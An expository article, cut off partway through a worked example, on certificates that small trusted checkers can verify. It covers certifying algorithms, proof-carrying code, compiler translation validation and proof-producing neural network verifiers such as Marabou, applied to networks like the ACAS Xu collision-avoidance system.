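# Explanations of neural networks as certificates that a small checker can verify

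## What a certificate is and why a weak checker can rely on it

In computer science, a certificate is finite evidence for a stated claim. A program can check this evidence without trusting whoever produced it. Programmers first used certificates to catch faults in ordinary software. Researchers have since begun to build them for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Reading those numbers does not tell a person what the network will do.

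Certificates are most useful where one party knows much more than another. Suppose a company trains a network to control the brakes of a car and claims that the network always brakes in time. The company may have used a powerful AI system to analyse the network, and it has an interest in the answer. A regulator has to decide whether to allow the car on the road and cannot repeat the analysis. The regulator cannot test every input either, because even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256<sup>784</sup> forms, a number with 1,889 digits.

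The *producer* makes the certificate. It may be a person, a program or an AI system, may use years of computer time, and may be dishonest. The *checker* is a small program that the regulator trusts. It reads the claim and the certificate, then accepts or rejects.

### Finding and checking

Multiplication shows how this can work. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons multiplied two primes and published the result, 8,616,460,799, doubting that anyone else would ever learn the factors. The mathematician Derrick Norman Lehmer presented them in 1903. Finding them by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each further prime in turn means trying more than 8,000 primes, but anyone given the pair 89,681 and 96,079 can check it with one multiplication, even on paper, without knowing where the pair came from.

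The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of products of two secret primes as a challenge. One of them, the 250-digit RSA-250, took roughly 2,700 core-years to factor (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), according to *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020). A laptop can check the result by multiplying the two factors in a small fraction of a second. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". Lu gave almost no account of the method, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, but anyone could confirm the result with one division. Later that month Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published factors found with the AI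 model Claude for another RSA challenge number, which has 270 digits. Anyone can check these factors by multiplying them, without having to judge how reliable Claude is.

Lu's number shows that RSA-260 has a factor, but showing that the factor is prime takes a different kind of certificate. Claims about neural networks also differ in the kind of certificate they require. A producer can show that a network can misbehave by supplying one input on which it does, and the checker can confirm this by running the network once. To show that the network never misbehaves, the producer has to rule out misbehavior on every input.

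### Answers that come with a witness

Some "never" claims still have short certificates. Suppose a hundred guests must be split between two dining rooms so that no two enemies share a room. A seating plan that works proves that this is possible. Proving that it is impossible by checking every plan would mean ruling out 2<sup>100</sup> of them, about 10<sup>30</sup>. But a ring of five guests, each an enemy of the next and the last an enemy of the first, is enough to rule them all out. The rooms have to alternate around the ring, which puts the fifth guest in the same room as the first, and those two are enemies.

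*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) opens with the mathematical version of this puzzle. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an answer y and a witness w, the paper's term for a certificate. A checker then tests whether a condition W(x, y, w) holds. This test must be easy, and there must be an elementary proof that whenever W holds, y is a correct answer for x.

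Their greatest common divisor example shows how little the user has to understand. Suppose a program returns 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, with the witness (4, −5). The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The user doesn't need to know the harder theorem that such a pair of multipliers always exists.

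The two requirements exclude some alternatives. A complete log of the producer's computation is easy to check, but it supports the answer only if the producer's program was correct, which is in doubt. A checker that solves the whole problem again doesn't need a witness, but it saves no work.

The approach grew out of a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Näher had started. In 1991 the library gained a program that tests whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) is planar, meaning one can draw it without lines crossing. Two years later, a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in coding it. Later versions support every "non-planar" verdict by identifying a part of the graph that has one of two shapes that no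 planar graph can contain. The planarity module is 900 lines long, and its checkers total 130 lines.

Accepting a certificate confirms only one answer. As McConnell and colleagues stress, the program that produced the answer could still be wrong next time. With neural networks, however, the program's input is a whole network together with a claim about it, and the answer is that the claim holds, so one accepted certificate can cover billions of inputs to the network. If further training changes the weights, the network is a new one and needs a new certificate.

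A certificate can be long. Some colleagues urged McConnell et al. to allow only certificates that can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the input. They declined because this rule would have excluded many hard problems, including optimisation problems on which certificates had already worked. Checking time should therefore be measured in each case.

### What stays on trust

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to prove the intended behaviour. It includes the checker, the machine that runs it, and the *specification* (the exact mathematical statement of the behaviour to be proved), but not the certificate's producer.

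A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. A checker that rejects everything is sound, so soundness alone does not make a checker useful. A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it can settle every claim of the kind it handles.

Even very short checkers can be unsound. One LEDA program forms as many pairs as possible among people willing to meet each other, with nobody in two pairs. The program has 280 lines and its checker has 26. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) reports that a published version of this checker did not check that nobody was in two pairs.

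A checker can accept a wrong answer if it doesn't test whether the offered pairs share a person. In its simplest form, the witness is a set of marked people such that every possible pair includes at least one of them, so the number of separate pairs cannot exceed the number of marks. Suppose Bea would meet Ann or Carl, but Ann and Carl would not meet each other. A producer marks Ann and Carl and offers the pairs Ann–Bea and Bea–Carl. Without the test, the checker accepts because there are two marks and two pairs, although Bea is in both pairs and the true maximum is one.

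Alkassar and colleagues list three things one must prove before a checker's acceptance implies that the claim is true. The checker's code must test the intended condition, that condition must imply the claim, and the data in the computer's memory must correspond to the mathematical objects in the theorem. They proved all three for a version of the pairing checker written in C.

The specification can be wrong too, and no checker can detect the error. Writing checkers helped Mehlhorn and Näher find some hidden assumptions in their specifications, though, because a program cannot test a vague statement. For example, an early LEDA routine for splitting a graph into well-connected parts assumed that every point had at least one line attached.

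### A network with two neurons

A neural network computes in *layers*. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, which are fixed by training, and adds up the results, usually with a constant. Many networks then apply the function ReLU, written max(0, x), which replaces a negative sum with 0 and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The neuron is inactive if the sum is negative and active if it is positive. The neuron's output is its *activation*, which, unlike the weights, depends on the network's input.

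Here is a network with two inputs, a and b, a layer of two ReLU neurons, and one output y:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- y = h₁ + 0.9 h₂

The weights of the first neuron are 1 and −1, those of the second are −1 and 1, and the output layer has weights 1 and 0.9. For a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, the first neuron gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, so y = 0.5. Swapping the inputs makes the first neuron inactive and the second active, so y = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

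The claim to be certified is that for all a and b between 0 and 1, the output y approximates the distance |a − b| with an error of at most 0.1. Testing individual pairs cannot cover them all, but a proof needs only two cases. If a ≥ b, the second neuron is inactive, y equals a − b, and the error is zero. If a < b, the first neuron is inactive, y equals 0.9(b − a), and the error is 0.1(b − a), which is at most 0.1. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every pair and that the algebra in each is correct.

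This kind of proof requires much more computation for larger networks. Two neurons have at most four combinations of active and inactive states, while fifty can have more than 10<sup>15</sup>.

Even the small proof is valid only for a network with exact weights. Neural network software commonly stores weights in a 32-bit format that cannot represent 0.9 exactly. The nearest available value is about 0.89999998. With that weight, the difference for a = 0 and b = 1 is about 0.10000002, so the claim is false for the network the machine runs.

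Errors of this kind also affect *neural network verifiers*, programs that search for an input violating a specification or prove that there is none. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, notes that bugs and numerical imprecision can make even complete verifiers unsound, and that an attacker can exploit this. Mature verifiers are also too large to prove correct in practice. She describes a remedy in which the verifier emits evidence that can be checked. This idea goes back to proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

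Her standard example of a specification is robustness. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, for every x,

where the bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants. In words, small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. The two-neuron network satisfies this around (0.7, 0.2): changing each input by at most 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.02.

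A proof about the network may not establish what the regulator wants to know. Komendantskaya describes a network that controls the brakes of a car following another car. Suppose the network provably brakes hard enough whenever the gap exceeds v²/2B, where v is the closing speed and B the braking rate. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that gap is 40 metres. Proving that the cars won't collide requires two more proofs, one about how sensor readings are converted into the network's inputs and one about how the cars move. If a sensor reports 60 metres when the gap is 30, the car may crash even though the network's certificate is still valid.

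### Three things called an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained network's weights and activations to work out what algorithm it implements. Its results are called explanations, and the word covers at least three different things.

An explanation can be a story that a person finds convincing, such as "the network measures how far apart its inputs are" for the two-neuron network. Several test runs would support this story, but swapping the inputs can change the network's output without changing the distance between them. Whether the story is true therefore depends on how much error is allowed, which the story doesn't specify. A machine could check it only after someone replaced "measures how far apart" with a formula and fixed the range of inputs and the permitted error.

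An explanation can also be a simplified model, meaning a simpler function that stands in for the network. In the example this is |a − b|. Its formula is already precise, so a program can compare it with the network on any number of inputs. But the result depends on which inputs are tested. Someone who happens to test only pairs with the larger number first will find perfect agreement. The model still lacks a limit on its error that holds for every input in the range, and evidence for that limit.

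Finally, a certificate can be a proof about the weights, like the argument by two cases. For a machine to check it, the producer has to write out each step using rules the checker knows, starting from the weights as the computer stores them and ending at the specification. A good simplified model can make such a proof much shorter, which is the idea behind compact proofs. A proof made up of ten million cases that no person will ever read would also establish the claim, but it wouldn't explain why the network behaves as it does.

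### Questions to put to each case

Certificates for packet filters, aircraft controllers and language models look very different, and comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. What does the certificate claim, and for which inputs? A guarantee for every input within a small distance of one photograph is far weaker than a guarantee for all photographs, though both can be called robustness. Who or what produces the evidence, and how much work does it take to check? If checking takes as much work as the original analysis, the regulator is protected against a faulty producer but has saved no work.

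The next question is what remains in the trusted base, down to the arithmetic of the weights, and the last is whether the evidence helps anyone understand the network. A regulator may not need this understanding, since an accepted proof settles the claim without it. An engineer who wants to know whether the same behaviour will survive another round of training will find the reason the claim holds more useful than the checker's verdict.

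## How packet filters and compilers came to carry checkable evidence

Proof-carrying code began with a speed problem in operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, can access all of a computer's memory, and ordinary programs sometimes need to run a small piece of their code inside it. One example is a packet filter, which examines each message (packet) arriving from the network and selects the ones the program should receive. A bug in the filter could overwrite the kernel's data and crash the whole machine.

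In the 1990s, kernels mostly guarded against unsafe packet filters with run-time checks. The Berkeley Packet Filter, then the standard system, interpreted a filter one instruction at a time and stopped it if it reached outside its permitted memory. Another method, software fault isolation, inserted checking instructions into the filter's machine code. Both methods repeat their checks for every packet. A digital signature adds no work per packet, but it shows only who supplied the filter, not whether it is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed supplying each filter with a proof of its safety. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the filter at full speed.

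### From a safety policy to a proof

The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy with three parts. A precondition lists what the kernel guarantees about the machine when it calls the code. A formula generator turns any program into a logical formula that is true only if the program makes no forbidden memory access. A set of proof rules defines which reasoning steps the kernel will accept.

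Necula and Lee illustrate this with a table that the kernel keeps for its users. Each entry has two words of eight bytes, a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both words, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the kernel calls the code, it puts the address of the tag in register r0 (a register is a storage slot inside the processor). The following program adds 1 to the data word if it is allowed to:

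1. r1 = r0 + 8
2. r0 = memory[r0 + 8]
3. r2 = memory[r1 − 8]
4. r0 = r0 + 1
5. if r2 = 0, go to 7
6. memory[r1] = r0
7. return

Steps 2 and 3 read from memory and step 6 writes to it. The generator works backwards from the last step. Step 6 requires that address r1 be writable. Step 5 weakens this to "if r2 is not 0, then r1 is writable". Step 3 adds the requirement that r1 − 8 be readable, and replaces r2 with the contents of that address. By the time the generator reaches step 1, every requirement refers to the original value of r0:

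- r0 + 8 is readable
- r0 + 8 − 8 is readable
- if memory[r0 + 8 − 8] is not 0, then r0 + 8 is writable.

The producer has to prove these three statements from the precondition, which guarantees that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable and that r0 + 8 is writable if memory[r0] is not 0. The only other fact the proof needs is that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Because the processor's 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2<sup>64</sup>, the proof rule for this step requires r0 to be a valid 64-bit value, which the precondition also guarantees.

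If someone deleted step 5, the generator's formula would require r0 + 8 to be writable regardless of the tag. That does not follow from the precondition, so no valid proof would exist. The kernel always runs the generator itself on the code it receives, and never relies on a formula from the producer. Changing the code after the proof is made will therefore usually change the formula too, and the old proof will no longer be valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is also safe.

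Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a notation called LF, in which a proof is an expression and the formula it proves is the expression's type. Checking a proof therefore means type-checking the expression, much as a compiler checks types to reject a program that adds a number to a word. Their checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on the table example.

### What the packet filters cost

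The policy for packet filters allowed code to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand for a 175 MHz DEC Alpha workstation.

| The filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
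| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, took five to ten seconds to find each proof, thousands of times longer than the kernel took to check it. When the prover got stuck, a programmer had to supply an arithmetic fact, such as "a number greater than 0 is at least 0". The prover kept these facts for later use and eventually handled most practical filters without help.

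On a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network, the filters ran about ten times as fast as the Berkeley versions and about 25% faster than versions with checks inserted by software fault isolation. Each proof had to be checked only once, and the filters' speed soon made up for the time this took. Including that time, the TCP filter overtook the Berkeley version after 1,200 packets and the software fault isolation version after 28,000, or roughly one second and half a minute at the network's average of about 1,000 packets per second.

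The proofs show only that the filters are safe. The policy doesn't restrict what answer a filter returns, so a filter that rejected every packet would pass. The filters are also short and have no loops. Necula and Lee tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop, by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

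### A trusted base of 2,668 lines

The kernel in this scheme still has to trust the formula generator and the proof rules, which encode a good deal of knowledge about programs. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to find how small the trusted base could be for a useful application. They removed the formula generator and stated the safety theorem directly in terms of the processor. Their theorem is that the program, when run on a Sparc processor, never executes an illegal instruction or reads or writes outside a given range of addresses.

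Their trusted base has 2,668 lines. Earlier measurements found 50,000 to 200,000 lines in Java virtual machines, which also run untrusted code, and 36,000 in an earlier proof-carrying system for Java. The checker itself is 803 lines of C. The other 1,865 lines state the theorem and the rules of logic: 295 for logic and arithmetic, 1,465 for the format and behavior of the Sparc's instructions, and 105 for the definition of safety. An error in those lines would lead the checker to accept correct proofs of the wrong theorem.

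Appel and colleagues also acknowledged that an attacker could study the checker and the C compiler used to compile it, find a bug in the compiler, and design a false proof that exploits it. The compiled checker has about 3,900 instructions, few enough for a determined person to read. The team could also run a proof through a second, independently written checker, but they had no second version of the 1,865 lines of specification.

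Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, even their trusted base would contain nearly one such bug, though its code is simpler and they examined it more closely.

A simple checker needs proofs to be more explicit. One collection of lemmas about Sparc programs came to 4.2 million nodes in the checker's proof format, and type-checking it took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz computer. The checker's designers accepted larger proofs because every technique for compressing them would have added code to the checker.

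### Checking each run of a compiler

A compiler translates a program that people can read into machine code and rewrites it to make it faster. Proving a whole compiler correct is extremely laborious, and every change to the compiler means redoing the proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation instead. After every run of the compiler, an analyser compares the original program with the compiled one and produces either a proof that the compiled program correctly implements the original or an example on which they differ. A simple proof checker then examines the proof, so nobody has to trust the analyser.

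Pnueli and colleagues tried this on a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. One of their programs reads a number, counts down to 1, then reads the next. In SIGNAL, each step of the countdown happens all at once. The C version needs several assignments for the same step, and partway through them its variables match nothing in the source. They match at one place in the loop, just after the program writes its output and before it saves the value for the next round, so the analyser compares the two programs only there. It could find this place and the necessary invariants automatically because the researchers knew how this compiler arranges its code.

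Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to the GNU C compiler, gcc, which rewrites programs far more freely. The evidence is a *simulation relation*, a list of entries that each pair a point in the source program with a point in the target program and state equalities between their variables. The relation is correct if, for every entry, running both programs from the paired points with the equalities holding at the start produces the same function calls and returns, with the same values and memory contents.

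A simplified version of Necula's example shows how this works. The source fills an array a with the values g × i + 3:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = g*i + 3
    i = i + 1
```

Multiplication used to be slow, so a compiler may replace it with repeated addition:

```
k = 0;  r = 3;  s = g
while k < n:
    a[k] = r
    k = k + 1
    r = r + s
```

With g = 5 and n = 4, both write 3, 8, 13 and 18. To show that they agree for all values, the simulation relation pairs the top of one loop with the top of the other and states that k = i, s = g and r = g × i + 3, and that n and the memory are the same in both programs. The checker has three things to confirm:

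- **At the start**, i and k are 0, s is g, and r is 3, which equals g × 0 + 3.
- **In each round**, both programs make the same decision about whether to continue. If they do, the source writes g × i + 3 and the target writes r, which are equal.
- **After each round**, i and k have both grown by 1, and r has become g × i + 3 + g, which equals g × (i + 1) + 3. The relation holds again.

The argument covers any number of rounds, although the checker follows only one. It assumes that writes to the array never change g. If n is larger than the array, a write past its end could change g, and the two programs would then differ, because the target reads g once, before the loop, while the source reads it in every round. C compilers commonly make this assumption. Necula's validator makes it too, so it would not detect the difference.

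Checking a simulation relation is fairly simple, but finding one is difficult. Necula thought the compiler should ideally supply the relation, but he wanted to leave gcc unchanged, so he inferred it from information that gcc leaves behind. For example, gcc numbers its instructions and usually keeps the numbers when it rewrites them, and it also keeps source line numbers for debugging tools. If a guess about which parts correspond is wrong, the validator gets equations it cannot prove and raises a false alarm.

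The validator had 10,500 lines of code, about the size of one of gcc's optimisation passes. Necula ran it while compiling gcc itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). Checking a pass took about four times as long as running it. In the gcc run, the validator failed to prove 0.01% of the equations for the pass that reorders instructions, and 3.5% for the pass that avoids computing the same expression twice. For some optimisations, it raised false alarms on about one function in ten.

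### A modern validator and its limits

Compiler developers have since begun using translation validation in their work. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator for LLVM, the system behind compilers for C++, Rust, Swift and other languages. The validator translates the source and target into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a general-purpose automatic solver.

Alive2 checks for *refinement*, which is weaker than equality. The target may do only what the source allows, but the source may allow several behaviors. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that divides x by y. LLVM leaves the behavior undefined when y is 0, so the compiler may replace the function with one that returns 8888 in that case and x/y otherwise. The reverse replacement is wrong because it would make a defined result undefined.

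By 2021 Lopes and colleagues had used Alive2 to report 47 new bugs in LLVM, of which developers had fixed 28. Some of the disagreements were about the specification. LLVM's language manual was vague about how one instruction treats undefined values, and different parts of the compiler relied on different readings, of which at least five were possible. The developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could say which parts were wrong.

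The results on whole programs were more modest. While LLVM compiled SQLite, a database program with 141,000 lines of code, Alive2 examined about 12,200 pairs, each a function before and after optimisation. It proved 2,314 of the translations correct and found 38 incorrect. It ran out of time or memory on about 2,200, and more than 7,500 used features it did not support.

Alive2 also does without a small checker. Its trusted base includes its own 23,000 lines of C++, the code that reads LLVM programs, and Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six soundness bugs. It follows loops for only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a bug that appears later. When they tested it on 36 known bugs, it missed seven. This tradeoff is reasonable for finding bugs, since developers have to spend time on every alarm and Alive2 raises very few false ones. But a regulator who has to rely on an acceptance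 needs a sound checker, even if it rejects some correct claims.

### A proof that travels with the weights

Proof-carrying code adapts quite directly to neural networks. The weights replace the machine code. The safety policy consists of a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs, and a formal description of the network's arithmetic. Whoever deploys the network runs a formula generator on the weights, checks the attached proof, and uses the network without further checks.

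For the two-neuron network in the previous section, the generator would produce a formula that defines h₁, h₂ and y and states that y is within 0.1 of |a − b|. Changing the weight 0.9 to 0.8 after this formula was proved would change the formula. The new formula would have no valid proof, because the error would reach 0.2 at a = 0 and b = 1. Changing the weight to 0.95 instead would make the network more accurate, but the old proof would probably not match the new formula.

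A formal description of a neural network could be much shorter than one of a processor. Appel and colleagues had to describe some 250 Sparc instructions, whereas a simple ReLU network only multiplies, adds and takes a maximum. Rounding complicates this, because the result of a long sum depends on the number format and the order of the additions. TorchLean, a framework for describing networks inside a proof assistant, is one attempt to specify these details formally.

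A network is usually part of a larger program, and the braking example needed separate proofs about the network, its sensor readings and the cars' motion. Komendantskaya states the proofs about sensor readings and motion so that they hold for any network with the required property. Engineers who retrain the network therefore have to replace only the proof about the network.

When code was hard to prove safe, Necula and Lee could also add a run-time check to make the proof easier. The same method works for some properties of neural networks. If a final step replaces any output above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0, the output must lie between 0 and 1, and the proof can ignore the weights. But such a step can enforce only conditions that a program can test as it runs. It could make the two-neuron network approximate |a − b| only by computing |a − b| itself, which would make the network unnecessary.

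### An explanation as the source program

Translation validation suggests a different kind of certificate. The explanation is a short, readable program, which serves as the source, with the network as the target. The certificate is a simulation relation that links the program's variables to the network's activations. Some researchers instead use part of the network, called a circuit, as the explanation and compare it with the whole network.

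A readable program for the two-neuron network could be:

```
d = a - b
return |d|
```

The simulation relation pairs the point after the program's first line with the network's middle layer, and requires that h₁ = max(0, d) and h₂ = max(0, −d). These equations follow from the weights of the two neurons. At the output, the relation requires that y differ from the returned value by at most 0.1. This bound follows from the two cases of the earlier proof, which are now d ≥ 0 and d < 0.

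The producer has to choose a relation strong enough for the proof. The equation h₁ − h₂ = d is also true and looks like a natural description of how the network stores the difference, but it is too weak. For d = 0.2, it would also allow h₁ = 5.2 and h₂ = 5, which would give y = 9.7. The proof also needs the fact that the two neurons are never active together.

Necula's relations consist of exact equalities, while this one needs a tolerance at the output. Tolerances can grow from layer to layer. If another layer multiplied y by 10, the error of 0.1 would become an error of 1. In a deep network, the accumulated tolerance may be too large to be useful.

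Refinement also has a counterpart in explanations of neural networks. An explanation might cover only some inputs and allow any output for the rest, just as LLVM allows any result for division by zero. That would let researchers certify what they understand about a network before they understand all of it. It would also let a producer offer an explanation that allows almost any output, so the regulator would have to read the explanation as carefully as any other specification.

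### Where the comparison breaks down

Compilers preserve much of a program's structure. Each pass of gcc makes a limited kind of change, and Necula compared the program before and after every pass, so no single comparison had to cover the whole translation from source to machine code. Some compiler optimisations change the program too much for this method. If a compiler swaps an inner loop with an outer one, for instance, the two versions do their work in a different order and may have no matching intermediate points. *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* uses simulation relations for optimisations that preserve a program's structure and develops special rules for those that modify it.

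Training has no source program whose behaviour it must preserve. Comparing the network before and after each small training step would not substitute for one, because a training step is supposed to change the network's behaviour, while a compiler pass is supposed to leave the program's behaviour as it was. A chain of such comparisons would also lead back to the random weights at the start of training, which implement nothing worth certifying.

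Training also leaves no hints about what the parts of a network do. The network in the example computes the same function if we swap its two neurons along with their weights, or if we double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve the weight out of it. A variable of the explanation could therefore appear at any position in a layer and on any scale, or only as a combination of several neurons, as d does here.

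This makes certificates harder to find but no harder to trust. Necula's guesses about gcc could be wrong, but a wrong guess caused a false alarm at worst. Similarly, a researcher or an AI system could propose links between variables and activations based on experiments or a hunch, and a sound checker would reject the ones that fail. Whether anyone can find good enough links for a large network depends on the producer's skill and computing power.

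Branching is a more serious difficulty. Necula and Lee warned that proofs could grow exponentially with program length, especially if a program has many conditional steps in a row with no loops between them. They had not yet run into the problem, and suspected that this was because people find such programs hard to understand and so tend not to write them. A ReLU network has this form, with one conditional step for every neuron and no loops.

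Their remedy was to state what holds at some point in the middle and prove the parts before and after it separately. For a network, the natural points are between the layers. The proof is shorter, but it may establish less. In the two-neuron network, if we state only that h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, we can prove that y is at most 1.9. The true limit is 1, because only one neuron is active at a time, but that fact isn't included in the statement about the middle layer.

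The specification is the hardest part to carry over to neural networks. Appel and colleagues specify memory safety in 105 lines, on top of the description of the processor, and the same lines apply to every program. A compiler's validator needs no separate specification, because the source program serves as one. Robustness is the nearest equivalent to memory safety for networks, since one short formula applies to many of them. Like memory safety, it is undemanding, because a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust. Nobody can write down a formula for most of what people want from a network, such as recognising a pedestrian.

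The comparison with compilers holds best when a network replaces an existing program. In Komendantskaya's braking example, engineers train the network to imitate a simple conventional controller, which can then serve as the source program. Such cases are exceptions because, as she notes, people usually turn to machine learning when they have examples of the right outputs but no general algorithm for computing them.

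## Proving that a collision-avoidance network has no bad input

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers later trained 45 neural networks that can replace the table and together need less than three megabytes.

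Each network receives five numbers: the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, and the aircraft's own speed. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The advice is either to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which means not turning. The system chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

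In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked the networks against ten specific requirements rather than against the old table. The table could serve as the source program in a translation validation, but it is discrete, while the networks also cover the situations between its entries and can sometimes outperform it. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad input that nobody simulated.

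### A query and its two possible answers

A *verification query* is the question of whether any input in a given region makes a network produce a forbidden output. One requirement for ACAS Xu is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers turn this into a query by writing an interval for each of the five inputs and a condition on the scores. The forbidden outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

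If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the network violates the requirement. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the requirement holds for every input in the region. Because the region covers a class of encounters, an UNSAT result is a much broader guarantee than robustness around a single input.

A SAT answer comes with its own certificate, the input that violates the requirement. Katz and colleagues tested 36 networks against the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and found violating inputs for 35 of them. The problem later turned out to be with the requirement. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is distant.

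An UNSAT answer has no such evidence. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 networks that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in one kind of head-on encounter. The proof took almost eight hours of computing and 52,080 case distinctions. Anyone relying on the result had to trust their program. It used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 steps, the program measured the accumulated rounding error and, if it was too large, recomputed its equations from the originals. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

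In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) made the Marabou verifier produce a certificate with each UNSAT answer. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that did so.

### Splitting the network into linear cases

Marabou treats a network as a list of equations. Each neuron has one variable for its input, which is a weighted sum, and one for its output. The weighted sums are linear equations, which only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add them up. The query adds lower and upper bounds on the network's inputs and outputs. To decide whether the linear equations have a solution within given bounds, Marabou uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method that repeatedly adds multiples of one equation to another.

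The ReLU function is not linear, but it is linear in each of its two states. Its output is 0 for inputs of 0 or less and equals the input for inputs of 0 or more.

Marabou first ignores the link between each neuron's input and output and solves only the linear part of the query. If the linear part has no solution, neither does the full query. If Marabou finds a solution that also satisfies every ReLU, the query is SAT. Otherwise it picks a neuron and creates two smaller queries, one in which the neuron is inactive and one in which it is active, and repeats the procedure on both. This *case splitting* produces a tree, and the query is UNSAT if every branch ends in a linear problem without a solution.

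In the worst case the tree doubles in size with each neuron, so verifiers split on as few neurons as possible. If bounds derived from the equations show that a neuron's input is always positive, the neuron must be active, and the verifier doesn't need to split on it. In the earlier ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined the state of all the others.

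### A contradiction made of multipliers

The certificate is a *proof tree* with the same shape as the search. Each branching point records a case split, and each end point, or leaf, contains a *Farkas vector* as evidence that its linear problem has no solution. A Farkas vector is a list with one multiplier for each equation.

Suppose V is the list of all variables, the equations are A·V = 0, and each variable lies between a lower bound in the list l and an upper bound in the list u. The version of Farkas' lemma that Isac and colleagues use states that exactly one of the following is true:

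- Some V within the bounds satisfies A·V = 0.
- There is a list of multipliers w such that wᵀ·A·V < 0 for every V within the bounds.

Both cannot hold, because if V satisfied the equations, every row of A·V would be 0, and so would any weighted sum of the rows. So a sum that is negative for every V within the bounds rules out a solution. The harder half of the lemma is that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. The producer needs this to be sure of finding a certificate, but the checker does not rely on it, just as someone checking a greatest common divisor doesn't need to know why the two multipliers exist.

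To test a vector, the checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives a sum c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + ⋯. It then computes the largest value this sum can take, using the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one. If this value is below 0, the leaf is correct.

### A complete proof for a small network

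Isac and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons in a row. With b for a neuron's input and f for its output, the network computes:

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = max(0, b₁)
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = max(0, b₂)
- y = f₂

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The linear part consists of three equations:

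1. x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
2. −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
3. f₂ − y = 0

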